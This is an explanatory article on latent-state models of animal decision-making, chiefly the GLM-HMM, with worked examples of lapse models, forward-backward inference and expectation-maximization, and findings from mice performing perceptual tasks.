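# Inferring Switching Strategies and Goals from Animal Behavior with Latent-State Models

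## The problem and the basic models

Latent-state models of behavior are statistical models that explain an animal's choices by a condition that nobody observes directly, such as how attentive or thirsty the animal is. Neuroscientists fit these models to records of choices, often thousands per animal. One family of models divides the record into stretches in which the animal followed different strategies. A strategy is a rule that turns what the animal sees and remembers into choice probabilities. A second family attributes goals to the animal and lets their importance change over time. The same mathematics applies to any agent whose choices are recorded, including trained AI systems.

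Part of the motivation for these models is an old puzzle about why rodents trained on simple perceptual tasks get so many easy trials wrong. Psychologists call an error made despite strong evidence a lapse, and lapses can make up 10 to 20% of all trials in rodent experiments, according to Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. Ignorance of the task is a poor explanation, because rodents that lapse this often sometimes perform with nearly 100% accuracy (Simons Foundation, *In Mapping Mistakes, a Window to the Inner Mind*, 2022). Human observers lapse much less often. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, treat a human lapse rate above 6% as a sign that the experiment went wrong, and suggest encouraging or replacing an observer who really does lapse that often.

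### A two-choice trial

The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, uses a task that many later analyses rely on. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes how seven laboratories trained 140 mice on it. The mouse sits with its head fixed in front of a screen and its paws on a small wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right half of the screen, and the mouse must turn the wheel to move the patch to the center. It gets a drop of sugar water if it turns the wheel correctly, and a burst of noise and a longer wait for the next trial if it doesn't.

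The experimenters control the difficulty through the contrast of the stripes. At 100% the patch is obvious, at 6% it is faint, and at 0% it is invisible. On the easy trials (contrasts of 50% and 100%), the mice still chose the wrong side 9.5% of the time on average. That figure probably understates how often mice make such errors, because it comes from sessions in which each mouse met the laboratories' standard for proficiency, which included a cap on lapses.

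The psychometric curve plots the share of rightward choices against the strength of the stimulus, which ranges from a full-contrast patch on the left to a full-contrast patch on the right. The curve is usually S-shaped, with mostly left choices at one end and mostly right choices at the other. The slope in between is steeper when the animal is better at telling the sides apart.

The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic choice rule. The rule adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

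P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (stimulus weight × signed contrast) + bias

Signed contrast runs from −1 (full contrast, left) to +1 (full contrast, right). Suppose a mouse has a stimulus weight of 6 and a bias of 0.5 toward the right. With no stimulus, s is 0.5 and the mouse goes right 62% of the time. A patch of 12.5% contrast on the right raises s to 1.25 and the probability to 78%. The same patch on the left gives s = −0.25, so the mouse wrongly goes right on 44% of trials. At full contrast on the right, s is 6.5 and the probability is 99.8%, so under this rule the mouse should almost never miss an obvious patch.

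Besides the stimulus, the sum often includes the animal's previous choice or the side on which the previous stimulus appeared. A large weight on the previous choice describes an animal that keeps making the same choice. A large weight on the previous stimulus side describes one that repeats a rewarded choice and abandons an unrewarded one. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025) call each different set of weights a different strategy.

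### Lapses as coin flips

The logistic rule cannot produce 10% errors on obvious stimuli unless the whole curve becomes shallow, which would wrongly imply poor eyesight. The classic lapse model fixes this with two extra numbers, γ_R and γ_L, the probabilities of a rightward and a leftward choice made without regard to the stimulus:

P(right) = γ_R + (1 − γ_R − γ_L) × 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The curve now levels off at γ_R on the left and at 1 − γ_L on the right. If both values are 0.1 for the imaginary mouse, its probability of going right for a full-contrast patch on the right falls from 99.8% to 90%. The formula is still in everyday use. For example, *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* (2026) fits a curve with two lapse parameters to each mouse's sessions.

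Researchers judge such formulas by their likelihood, the probability that a model with particular parameter values assigns to the recorded data. If the trials are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Suppose the mouse goes right for the faint patch on the right, left for a 50% patch on the left, and then left for a full-contrast patch on the right, which is a clear lapse. The logistic rule alone gives these choices probabilities of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.0015, so the likelihood is about 0.001. With the lapse terms, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.84 and 0.10. The likelihood is then 0.061, nearly 60 times higher, because the lapse is far more probable under this model and the other two choices are only slightly less probable.

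Fitting a model means looking for the parameter values with the highest likelihood, and one odd trial can change those values a lot. Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with an observer who answers 49 trials correctly at the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. That error lowers the fitted curve's slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the curve has to rise to 100%, but hardly changes it if the curve may level off slightly lower.

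Ashwood and colleagues describe the lapse model as an animal flipping a biased coin before every trial. With probability γ_R + γ_L the animal lapses, which means it ignores the stimulus and goes right with probability γ_R / (γ_R + γ_L). Otherwise it follows the logistic rule. Averaging over the two cases gives the formula above. This description shows that the model assumes lapses are independent from one trial to the next. The imaginary mouse lapses on 20% of trials, and since half of its blind guesses are correct, it gets about 10% of easy trials wrong.

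In this model, a lapse on one trial doesn't change the probability of a lapse on the next, so lapses should be scattered throughout the session. At a lapse rate of 20%, a run of lapses should last 1.25 trials on average.

Most proposed causes of lapses fit this picture, such as wandering attention or a slipping paw. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, argue instead that lapses are a form of exploration, in which an animal that is unsure which action is more rewarding sometimes tries the one that seems worse. Their rats judged whether a series of flashes or clicks was fast or slow. They lapsed on 17% of trials with flashes and 21% with clicks, but on only 6% with both together. If slipping paws were the cause, the lapse rate should be the same on all three kinds of trial. But the exploration account can still treat each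 trial separately, and Ashwood and colleagues object that all the existing explanations, including this one, did so.

### Why the order of trials matters

A psychometric curve pools all trials with the same stimulus, regardless of when they happened. Suppose a second mouse watches the screen closely for long stretches and then ignores it for a while. If it ignores the screen on 20% of trials overall, like the coin-flipping mouse, and guesses evenly when it does, the two mice have the same curve. Ashwood and colleagues show this with an example model that has three persistent latent states (hidden conditions of the animal, each with its own strategy) and a psychometric curve indistinguishable from that of the classic lapse model.

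A similar curve can arise without any inattention. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that adds up evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, with a starting point that shifts with recent choices and rewards. After a run of rewards on the right, the animal starts close to the right-hand bound and needs little evidence to go right. Every choice still depends on the evidence, but the average curve across trials flattens out short of 0 and 100%, much as if the animal had occasionally guessed. Gupta and colleagues call these errors apparent lapses and reserve "true lapse" for a choice that ignores the evidence. With strong enough stimuli, their curve would keep rising where the classic one stays flat, but an experiment that never presents such stimuli would miss the difference.

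The curve doesn't show how the errors arose, so the next step is to look at their order. One simple check is how often a mouse that makes an error on one easy trial also makes an error on the next. For the coin-flipping mouse this happens about 10% of the time, the same as its error rate on any other easy trial. The rate should be much higher for a mouse that stops paying attention for long stretches.

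The simplest model with that kind of memory is a Markov chain, a sequence of conditions in which the probability of the next condition depends only on the present one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, compare it to forecasting tomorrow's weather from today's without looking at yesterday's. For the drifting mouse, suppose that an attentive trial is followed by another attentive trial with probability 0.975 and by an inattentive one with probability 0.025, while an inattentive trial is followed by another inattentive one with probability 0.9. The transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each present condition. In the long run this mouse is inattentive on 20% of trials, like the coin-flipper, but its inattentive spells last ten trials on average. After an error on one easy trial, its chance of an error on the next is about 45%. The probability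 that five trials in a row are all inattentive is 0.13, against 0.0003 for the coin-flipper.

However, an experimenter can observe only a mouse's choices, not whether it is attentive. A hidden Markov model deals with this by combining a Markov chain of hidden states with the probabilities of each observation in each state. In an example Jurafsky and Martin take from Jason Eisner, a climatologist in the year 2799 has lost the weather records for one summer but has found a diary of how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. He eats one, two or three with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on hot days, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on cold days. The first day is hot with probability 0.8, a hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6, and a cold day follows a cold day with probability 0.5.

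Suppose the diary reads three, one, three. Eight sequences of weather could have produced these entries. The joint probability of the sequence hot, cold, hot and this diary is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 for the weather times 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 for the ice creams, or 0.0128. Adding the corresponding probabilities for the other seven sequences gives the likelihood of the diary, about 0.029. Hot, cold, hot accounts for 45% of that total, so it is the most probable sequence but still more likely to be wrong than right. Neuroscientists want long records partly because three entries provide very little evidence.

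For the mouse, the latent state takes the place of the weather and the choices take the place of the ice creams. The GLM-HMM, the main model for strategies, also gives each latent state its own logistic choice rule, so the animal's choices depend on both its state and what it sees.

### From strategies to goals

In the wheel task, turning left or right does not change which stimulus comes next, but in a maze every turn determines where the animal will be and what it can reach from there. The standard description of such a situation is a decision process, which consists of a set of locations (called "states" in the papers), the actions available at each, the probabilities of ending up at each location after an action, a reward function and a discount factor. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses a decision process to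 describe mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, where at each one a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back.

The reward function assigns a number to each location, or to each action at each location, for how much the animal is assumed to value it. The discount factor shrinks rewards that are further in the future. For example, a mouse might be at a junction with its nest one step to the left and a water spout three steps to the right. Water has a reward of 1, the nest 0.6 and everywhere else 0, and the trip ends when the mouse reaches either the water or the nest. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the water is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, at the junction and the nest is worth 0.54, so the mouse should go right. With a discount factor of 0.5, the water is worth 0.125 and the nest 0.3, so the mouse should go left, even though the reward for water is still 1.

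A policy gives the probability of each action at each location. This mouse's policy might be to turn right at the junction 80% of the time and left 20% of the time, and to walk straight on in the corridors. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. One use they propose is to find out what reward function a natural system is optimizing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. Real animals are not optimal, so the models for mice assume only that better actions are more probable.

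Suppose the mouse at the junction reliably goes to the water, and the discount factor is known to be 0.9. If the mouse is choosing well, water three steps away must be worth more to it than the nest one step away, so the reward for water must be at least 1.23 times the reward for the nest. Rewards of 1 and 0.6 meet this condition, as do 10 and 2. Observing more paths from more starting points narrows the range of possible rewards, but some ambiguity always remains.

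Strategies and policies describe how an animal chooses. A goal is what the researcher takes the animal to want, expressed as a reward function. Either kind of account can often explain the same behavior. A mouse that turns right at a junction every evening may be repeating its last turn or seeking the water on that side. Moving the water spout to the left would help distinguish the two, because a mouse repeating its last turn would keep going right, while one seeking water would turn left once it discovered the change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives as one reason for learning reward functions that they remain useful when the environment changes mildly, such as when it gains new locations.

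A switch of strategy is therefore not by itself evidence of a switch of goal. A mouse that stops watching the screen and turns the wheel left forty times in a row may want its sugar water as much as before, and will still get it on about half the trials.

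## How the GLM-HMM works

The GLM-HMM describes such a mouse with three sets of numbers. The initial probabilities, π, give its chance of starting a session in each latent state. The other two sets are the transition matrix, A, and a list of weights, w, for each state's logistic choice rule. With K latent states, the whole model is:

P(state k on trial 1) = π_k

P(state k on trial t, given state j on trial t − 1) = A_jk

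P(right on trial t, given state k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_k · x_t))

Here x_t is the list of inputs on trial t, and w_k · x_t is their weighted sum in state k. Researchers observe only the inputs and the choices, and have to estimate everything else.

For the wheel task, Ashwood and colleagues used four inputs:

- the signed contrast of the patch, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1
- a constant 1, whose weight is the bias toward one side
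- the previous choice, coded −1 for left and +1 for right
- "win-stay, lose-switch", which is the previous choice multiplied by +1 if it earned a reward and by −1 if it didn't

The fourth input is −1 after a rewarded left turn and +1 after an unrewarded one. After an unrewarded left turn, a positive weight therefore pushes the mouse to the right. Such a turn means that the patch was on the right, so this input records the side of the previous patch. Ashwood and colleagues analyzed only the first 90 trials of each session, when the patch was equally likely to appear on either side. To get as much sugar water as possible, a mouse should have used the contrast and ignored the other three inputs.

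For example, a mouse might have an engaged state and a left-biased state. In the engaged state, the stimulus weight is 6 and the other weights are zero. In the left-biased state, the weights are 1 for the stimulus, −1.5 for bias, 0.3 for the previous choice and 0.4 for win-stay, lose-switch. This example uses unscaled contrast to keep the arithmetic simple. If a faint patch of 12.5% contrast appears on the right just after a rewarded left turn, the mouse goes right with probability 0.68 in the engaged state and 0.11 in the left-biased state. If the left turn had gone unrewarded, the probability would be 0.22 in the left-biased state and still 0.68 in the engaged state.

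With three latent states and four inputs, the model has 20 free parameters: 12 weights, 6 transition probabilities and 2 initial probabilities. The inputs depend on the task. In *Cerebellar acceleration of learning in an evidence-accumulation task*, mice lick to one side or the other after feeling puffs of air on both sides, and the inputs include the difference in the number of puffs, the last two choices and the side of the last reward. The choice of inputs matters because the model can tell two strategies apart only if their weights differ on at least one input.

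### The lapse model as a special case

The classic lapse model is a GLM-HMM with two latent states and some heavy restrictions. The first state has the ordinary logistic rule. In the second, every weight is zero except the bias, which equals log(γ_R / γ_L) and reproduces the blind guesses of the lapse model. The transition matrix has two identical rows:

| | to engaged | to lapse |
|---|---|---|
| from engaged | 1 − γ_R − γ_L | γ_R + γ_L |
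| from lapse | 1 − γ_R − γ_L | γ_R + γ_L |

If the rows of the transition matrix are identical, the current state has no influence on the next one, which is equivalent to the coin flip before every trial. When γ_R and γ_L are both 0.1, each row is 0.8 and 0.2.

The general model drops these restrictions. The rows of the transition matrix can differ, so states can last, and there can be more than two states. A mouse in a disengaged state can also still pay some attention to the stimulus, as Enwereuzor points out in *A GLM-HMM deep dive*, a walk-through of the method and its code.

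### How long a state lasts

The diagonal of the transition matrix holds the stay probabilities, and these determine the dwell time. Suppose a mouse has just entered state k, and call its expected dwell time D. It spends one trial there for certain. With probability A_kk it then stays, and because a Markov chain has no memory of how long the mouse has been there, it can expect another D trials. So D = 1 + A_kk × D, which gives

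D = 1 / (1 − A_kk)

A stay probability of 0.96 gives a dwell time of 25 trials, 0.98 gives 50, and 0.99 gives 100. When the stay probability is near 1, a small error in estimating it can therefore cause a large error in the dwell time.

Visit lengths also vary widely around the average. The probability that a visit lasts exactly n trials is (1 − A_kk) × A_kk^(n − 1), which is highest for a single trial and falls as n increases. At a stay probability of 0.96, half of all visits end within 17 trials and a third within 10. A GLM-HMM therefore can't represent a state that reliably lasts about 25 trials. Ashwood and colleagues found that this distribution fit the biased states of an example mouse well but fit its engaged state less well, because the mouse was engaged for some entire sessions. They suggest a hidden semi-Markov model as a possible replacement because it allows other distributions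 of dwell times.

### Inferring the state from the choices

Suppose for now that the parameters are known and that a mouse has two latent states. In the engaged state it gets 5% of easy trials wrong, and in the left-biased state it goes left on 90% of trials regardless of what it sees. In both states, the probability of staying in the same state on the next trial is 0.96. The probability that the mouse starts the session engaged is 0.7. On the first trial, an obvious patch appears on the right, and the mouse goes left.

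The probability that the mouse is engaged and makes this error is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. The probability that it is left-biased and goes left is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The engaged state accounts for 0.035 out of a total of 0.305, so the probability of "engaged" falls from 0.7 to 0.11.

The mouse may switch states before the second trial, so the probability that it is now engaged is 0.115 × 0.96 + 0.885 × 0.04, or 0.146. Another obvious patch appears on the right, and the mouse goes left again. The same calculation gives 0.146 × 0.05 = 0.007 for the engaged state and 0.854 × 0.9 = 0.769 for the left-biased state. The probability that the mouse is engaged is now about 0.01.

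If lapses were independent, the probability of "engaged" would have returned to 0.7 before the second trial and dropped to 0.11 again after the second error. A GLM-HMM carries evidence forward from one trial to the next, so it can become nearly certain about the state after a few trials.

How much a choice reveals about the animal's state depends on the stimulus. If the second patch had been an obvious one on the left, a left turn would have been likely in either state (0.95 in the engaged state and 0.9 in the other), and the probability of "engaged" would have risen only from 0.146 to 0.152.

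This calculation is the forward pass. In general, a_t(k) is the probability of all choices up to trial t together with the mouse being in state k on that trial:

a_1(k) = π_k × P(choice 1, given state k)

a_t(k) = [sum over j of a_(t−1)(j) × A_jk] × P(choice t, given state k)

The sum of the last trial's values over all states is the likelihood of the session. Computing it directly, as in the ice-cream example, would mean summing over every possible sequence of states. With three states and 90 trials, there are 3^90 sequences, or about 10^43, whereas the forward pass needs only nine products of the form a × A per trial.

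The forward pass uses only the past, but later choices are informative too. The backward pass starts at the last trial, T, and works toward the first. It computes b_t(j), the probability of all the choices after trial t if the mouse is in state j on trial t:

b_T(j) = 1

b_t(j) = sum over k of A_jk × P(choice t+1, given state k) × b_(t+1)(k)

Multiplying the two and dividing by the likelihood of the session gives the posterior, the probability of each state on each trial given the whole session:

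q_t(k) = a_t(k) × b_t(k) / likelihood

Suppose that after its two errors, the imaginary mouse gets two more obvious right-side patches and turns right both times. The probability of "engaged" on each trial is then:

| Trial | Choice | Independent lapses | Forward pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left (wrong) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | left (wrong) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 3 | right (correct) | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
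| 4 | right (correct) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On the third trial, the forward pass still assigns a higher probability to the left-biased state, since one correct turn could be due to chance. The fourth trial makes that unlikely, so the backward pass raises the probability that the mouse was engaged on the third trial from 0.33 to 0.77. It also raises the probability for the second trial from 0.01 to 0.14, because the mouse must have become engaged around then.

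In a second experiment that Ashwood and colleagues analyzed, mice judged whether a light flashed faster or slower than 12 times a second, and made no choice on 21% of trials. The analysis set the choice probability to 1 for every state on those trials, so only the transition matrix changes the estimate of the mouse's state. For the imaginary mouse, a missed trial after the two errors would raise the probability of "engaged" from 0.01 to 0.05. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, instead treated a missing response as a third kind of choice with its own weights. Their model can therefore capture a mouse's tendency not to respond in a certain state, information that the first approach discards.

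The posterior for a trial also depends on the choice made on that trial. If researchers label each trial with its most probable state and then compare error rates between states, some of the difference arises because the errors helped determine the labels. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured how well the model predicts choices. They hid a fifth of the trials, inferred the states from the rest, and then predicted the hidden choices.

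### Estimating the parameters

Researchers don't know the states or the parameters in advance. They could infer the states with the two passes if they knew the parameters, and they could estimate the parameters from known states by counting transitions and fitting a separate logistic regression to the trials in each state. Expectation-maximization, the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models, starts with a guess at the parameters and alternates between inferring the states and re-estimating the parameters.

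The expectation step runs both passes with the current parameters. Besides the posterior for each trial, it computes the probability that the mouse was in state j on one trial and state k on the next:

q_t(j, k) = a_t(j) × A_jk × P(choice t+1, given state k) × b_(t+1)(k) / likelihood

The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. Each state's new initial probability is its posterior probability on the first trial of a session, averaged over all sessions. The new stay probability for the engaged state is the expected number of times the mouse stayed engaged from one trial to the next, divided by the expected number of engaged trials that had another trial after them in the session. Over the four trials in the table, these numbers are 1.015 and 1.023, so the stay probability rises from 0.96 to 0.99. For the left-biased state they are 1.25 and 1.98, so the stay probability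 drops to 0.63.

The weights have no such formula, so the algorithm fits a separate logistic regression for each state. Each regression uses all the trials and weights each one by the probability that the mouse was in that state. The third trial counts 0.77 toward the engaged state's weights and 0.23 toward the left-biased state's. The function that each regression maximizes has only one peak, so a standard optimizer can find the best weights given the current posteriors. The algorithm then repeats the expectation step with the new parameters, and stops when the fit no longer improves noticeably.

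Four trials are obviously too few to justify a stay probability of 0.63, and priors protect against such overreactions. Ashwood and colleagues maximized the likelihood multiplied by a prior probability for the parameters. For the weights, they used a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation σ, which penalizes large weights. For each row of the transition matrix they used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its effect on the update is easy to see:

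new A_jk = (α − 1 + expected transitions from j to k) / (K × (α − 1) + expected transitions from j)

Setting α to 1 leaves the counts unchanged, and setting it to 2 adds one imaginary transition of every kind. In the example, setting α to 2 would make the new stay probabilities 0.67 for the engaged state and 0.57 for the left-biased state. Both are far from 0.96 because the imaginary transitions outnumber the real ones, but over thousands of trials the imaginary transitions would make almost no difference. Ashwood and colleagues tried five values of σ and two of α, and kept the pair that best predicted held-out data. For both mouse experiments α was 2, while σ was 2 for the wheel task and 0.75 for the flashing light.

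### Starting points and matching states across animals

Each round of expectation-maximization improves the fit and never accepts a worse one, so the algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, where any small change to the parameters worsens the fit even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Researchers usually run it from many initial parameter values and keep the best result.

A second difficulty is that the states are numbered arbitrarily. Swapping the labels of states 1 and 2, along with their weights and transition probabilities, leaves the likelihood unchanged, and three states can be ordered in six ways. If researchers fit a separate model to each of 37 mice, state 1 might be the engaged state in one mouse and a biased state in the next.

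Ashwood and colleagues dealt with both difficulties in three stages. They first pooled the trials of all the animals and fitted a single logistic regression, which is a GLM-HMM with one state. They then fitted a model with K states to the same pooled data from 20 starting points. For each starting point, they set every state's weights to those from the first stage plus random noise, and used a transition matrix with 0.95 on the diagonal, also with noise. Finally, they used the best of the 20 solutions as the starting point for a separate fit to each mouse. Every mouse's fit began with state 1 as the engaged state, so the labels generally still matched across mice afterward. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same procedure with 50 starting points.

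Pooling may make animals look more alike than they are. Expectation-maximization tends to stop at the nearest local maximum of the likelihood, so when every animal's fit starts from the same pooled solution, the algorithm could miss a better solution for a mouse with an unusual strategy. According to Enwereuzor, Hulsey and colleagues instead fitted each mouse without a pooled stage. Similar states found in separate fits are stronger evidence that the animals share them, but the researchers then have to match up the states themselves.

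### Testing the method on simulated mice

Fitting a GLM-HMM always produces K states and a transition matrix, whether or not the animal has anything like them. One basic check is to simulate choices from a model with known parameters, fit a new model to those choices, and compare its parameters with the known ones.

Ashwood and colleagues simulated five data sets of 3,240 trials, using the three-state parameters from their pooled fit to the wheel task. In all five, a three-state model predicted held-out trials best, and in the example they present, the recovered weights and transition matrix were close to the true ones. For the flashing-light task, the pooled fit had four states that differed less from one another, and recovering them took 12,000 simulated trials. Based on these results, they kept 37 mice with at least 3,000 trials in the wheel task and 15 mice with more than 12,000 in the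 flashing-light task. At 90 trials per session, 3,000 trials requires 34 sessions with the same mouse.

The more important simulation tested whether the method would find persistent states in an animal that has none. Ashwood and colleagues generated another five data sets of 3,240 trials from the classic lapse model. In all five, the lapse model predicted held-out trials better than any GLM-HMM. When they fitted an unrestricted two-state GLM-HMM to these data, its transition matrix did not exactly match the true one, but it lacked the large stay probabilities they had found in real mice. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure did not create the long dwell times found in the mice.

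Both tests are limited because they used data generated by a GLM-HMM or its special case. They show that the method works when the model is right, but not what it does with an animal whose attention fades gradually. The simulated mice were also typical, and an individual with weaker differences between its states might need far more than 3,000 trials.

### Inputs that drive the transitions

The transition matrix has so far been the same on every trial, which means that in the model a mouse is as likely to disengage after ten rewards in a row as after ten failures, and as likely at the start of a session as at the end. Neuroscientists introduced this simplification to an older, more flexible model.

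Bengio and Frasconi proposed a model for turning one sequence into another in *An Input Output HMM Architecture* (1995). Each hidden state had two small neural networks, one to predict the output and one to predict the next state, and both received the current input. They trained the model with expectation-maximization. The GLM-HMM for mice replaces the output networks with logistic regressions and the next-state networks with fixed transition probabilities.

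Escola, Fontanini and colleagues (2011), in *Hidden Markov Models for the Stimulus-Response Relationships of Multistate Neural Systems*, adapted the idea to recordings from neurons, which may respond differently to the same stimulus depending on the state of the circuit. In their model, stimuli and the neurons' own recent activity could influence both the firing in each state and the switches between states. A 2019 study extended the model to animal behavior by analyzing the courtship songs of male fruit flies. The input can be large. In *Sex-specific behavioral feedback modulates sensorimotor processing and drives flexible social behavior*, a more recent study of fly courtship, the model uses 1,200 numbers to predict at each moment whether the male will produce one of two kinds of song or stay silent. These numbers are four seconds of history for ten measurements of the two flies' movements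 and positions, sampled 30 times a second.

Mohammadi and colleagues restored the input-driven transitions for the wheel task. In their version, the probability of moving from state i to state j is proportional to

e^(B_ij + v_j · u_t)

and dividing by the sum over all destinations makes the probabilities add up to 1. B_ij is a baseline for each pair of states, u_t is a list of inputs for the transitions, and v_j is a list of weights for the destination state j. The inputs are running averages of the mouse's recent choices, stimulus sides and rewards, with the latest trials counting most, plus three curves that let the transitions change over the first 100 trials while the mouse warms up.

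Suppose the baseline stay probability is 0.96 in both an engaged and a disengaged state, and recent reward has a weight of −0.5 for the engaged state and +0.5 for the disengaged state. When the reward input is 0, both stay probabilities remain at 0.96. When it is 1, the stay probability falls to 0.90 in the engaged state and rises to 0.98 in the disengaged state. If the input stayed at 1, the expected dwell time would fall from 25 trials to about 10 in the engaged state and rise from 25 to about 66 in the disengaged state.

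The transition weights depend only on the destination state, so anything that makes the mouse more likely to enter a state must also make it stay there longer. Using separate weights for every pair of states would remove this restriction, but a four-state model would then need 16 sets of weights instead of 4. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the chance of entering a given state did not differ significantly with the state the mouse came from, which supports the simpler form for this data set.

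They also tested the extension on simulated mice. When inputs drove the simulated transitions, the extended model beat the fixed-matrix model by 0.009 bits per trial on held-out data, making each choice about 0.6% more probable on average. When the simulated transitions ignored the inputs, the two models did almost equally well, so the extra parameters did little harm.

A transition weight shows that an input predicts switches, not that it causes them. Over a session, a mouse collects rewards and also gets tired, so a positive weight on reward could reflect the rewards or the fatigue. An experimenter can test whether an input causes switches by changing it. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* did this with roundworms that switch between a state with many turns and one with long runs. The researchers manipulated the worms' sensory input using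 optogenetics, which controls cells with light, and confirmed that this input causes the switches.

### Where fitting breaks down

Local optima were a problem from the beginning. Bengio and Frasconi trained their model to recognize strings of zeros and ones that followed seven artificial grammars, using 20 random starts for each. On the easiest grammar 80% of the starts succeeded, but on two others only 10% did. The successful runs on those two still classified every new string correctly. If one start in ten finds the best solution, 20 starts will all miss it 12% of the time, and 50 starts will all miss it 0.5% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues report that their repeated fits agreed and conclude that they had found the global optimum. The agreement makes that likely, but there could still be a better solution that no start reached.

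Fitting from more starting points doesn't help when there are too few data. How well the transition matrix can be estimated depends on the number of switches between states, which is often much smaller than the number of trials. If each visit to a state lasts 20 trials on average, 3,000 trials contain about 150 switches. With three states there are six kinds of switch, so each off-diagonal probability is estimated from about 25 switches on average, and the probability of a rare kind from far fewer. Lawrence, Yezerets and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering internal states with a robust shared-state multi-neuron GLM-HMM framework*, name sparse data as one reason GLM-HMMs are difficult to fit to many neurons at once.

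Weights are also hard to interpret when two inputs are nearly identical. For example, the previous choice and the side of the previous patch differ only after an error. In a state where the mouse is right 90% of the time, their correlation is 0.8, and only one trial in ten helps to separate their weights. The model can then predict choices well while dividing the influence between the two inputs almost arbitrarily, which makes it hard to tell whether the mouse is repeating its previous choice or following rewards.

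States are hardest to tell apart when the mouse behaves almost the same way in both. In the worked example, a single error on an obvious right-side patch was 18 times as probable in one state as in the other. By contrast, suppose a mouse goes left on 60% of trials in one state and 50% in the other. A left turn is then only 1.2 times as probable in the first state, and a right turn is slight evidence against that state. It would take about 140 trials on average to gather as much evidence as that single error provided. If the mouse stays in each state for only 25 trials, it will have switched several times by then, and its state on a given trial can't be reliably recovered, however much computation is used. Many more sessions would still improve the estimates of the weights and the transition matrix, which is why the flashing-light task needed four times as many trials as the wheel task.

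## What the GLM-HMM found in mice, flies, rats and humans

The best-known GLM-HMM result comes from 37 mice in the wheel task. Ashwood and colleagues found that, for every mouse, a model with three latent states predicted held-out sessions better than a single logistic rule or the classic lapse model did. Most of the mice had one engaged state, with a large stimulus weight and small weights on everything else, and two biased states, in which they favored the left or the right and the stimulus affected their choices much less. Lapses occurred mainly in the biased states, which lasted for many trials.

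### Thirty-seven mice at the wheel

One example mouse completed 5,040 trials in 56 sessions and chose correctly on 80% of them. It was right on 90% of its engaged trials, but on only 60% of its left-biased trials and 58% of its right-biased ones. It spent 69% of its trials engaged, so the biased states account for 31% of its trials but about 65% of its errors. Part of the difference in accuracy between states may arise because errors influence how trials are labeled.

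This mouse changed state at least once in 71% of its sessions and more than once in 59%, even though the analysis covered only 90 trials per session. Differences between good days and bad days alone would not explain these changes within sessions.

On 900 held-out trials, the three-state model made each choice about 9% more probable on average than the single logistic rule did, and 6% more probable than the lapse model. Multiplied over all 900 trials, these small advantages make the data roughly 10^35 and 10^24 times more probable under the three-state model. That is good reason to reject the two simpler models, but it doesn't show that the three-state model is right, because an untried model could beat it by just as much.

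Across all 37 mice, the median dwell time was 24 trials in the engaged state, 13 in the left-biased state and 12 in the right-biased state. Visits to the biased states lasted about ten times as long as a run of independent lapses would. The median mouse was engaged on 69% of trials, and the best mice on more than 90%. The mouse switched state at least once in 83% of the 2,017 sessions.

The three-state model correctly predicted about 82% of choices, 4.2 percentage points more than the single rule and 2.8 more than the lapse model. For one mouse, the gain over the single rule was 12 points. The average gain is modest because the models usually make the same prediction when an engaged mouse sees an obvious patch. Reproducing the order of the choices is a harder test. Real mice repeated the same choice in longer runs than they would have if they had always chosen correctly, and the GLM-HMM reproduced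 these runs more accurately than the lapse model did.

After the first 90 trials of a session, the patch appears mostly on one side for a while and then mostly on the other, so the biased states could be a habit that the mice carried over from these blocks. To test this, Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to four mice that had never experienced such blocks, and found similar states and dwell times. Four mice is a small sample, but if the biased states were only a carried-over habit, these mice should not have had them at all.

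### Other tasks and other species

For the 15 mice in the flashing-light task, Ashwood and colleagues used four latent states. Accuracy was 92% in the engaged state, 67% in the left-biased state and 77% in the right-biased state. In the fourth state, "win-stay", the mice tended to repeat a choice that had earned a reward but did not tend to switch after one that hadn't. None of the wheel mice had this state, which Ashwood and colleagues suggest may be due to the groups' different training.

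The mice in the flashing-light task also started slowly, typically beginning a session in a biased state. They were unlikely to become engaged within the first 50 trials, whereas most of the wheel mice were probably engaged from the first trial. Warming up doesn't explain all of their switches, because they kept switching after the first 100 trials. Ashwood and colleagues looked for signs of tiredness or a full stomach at the end of sessions, but found no consistent pattern.

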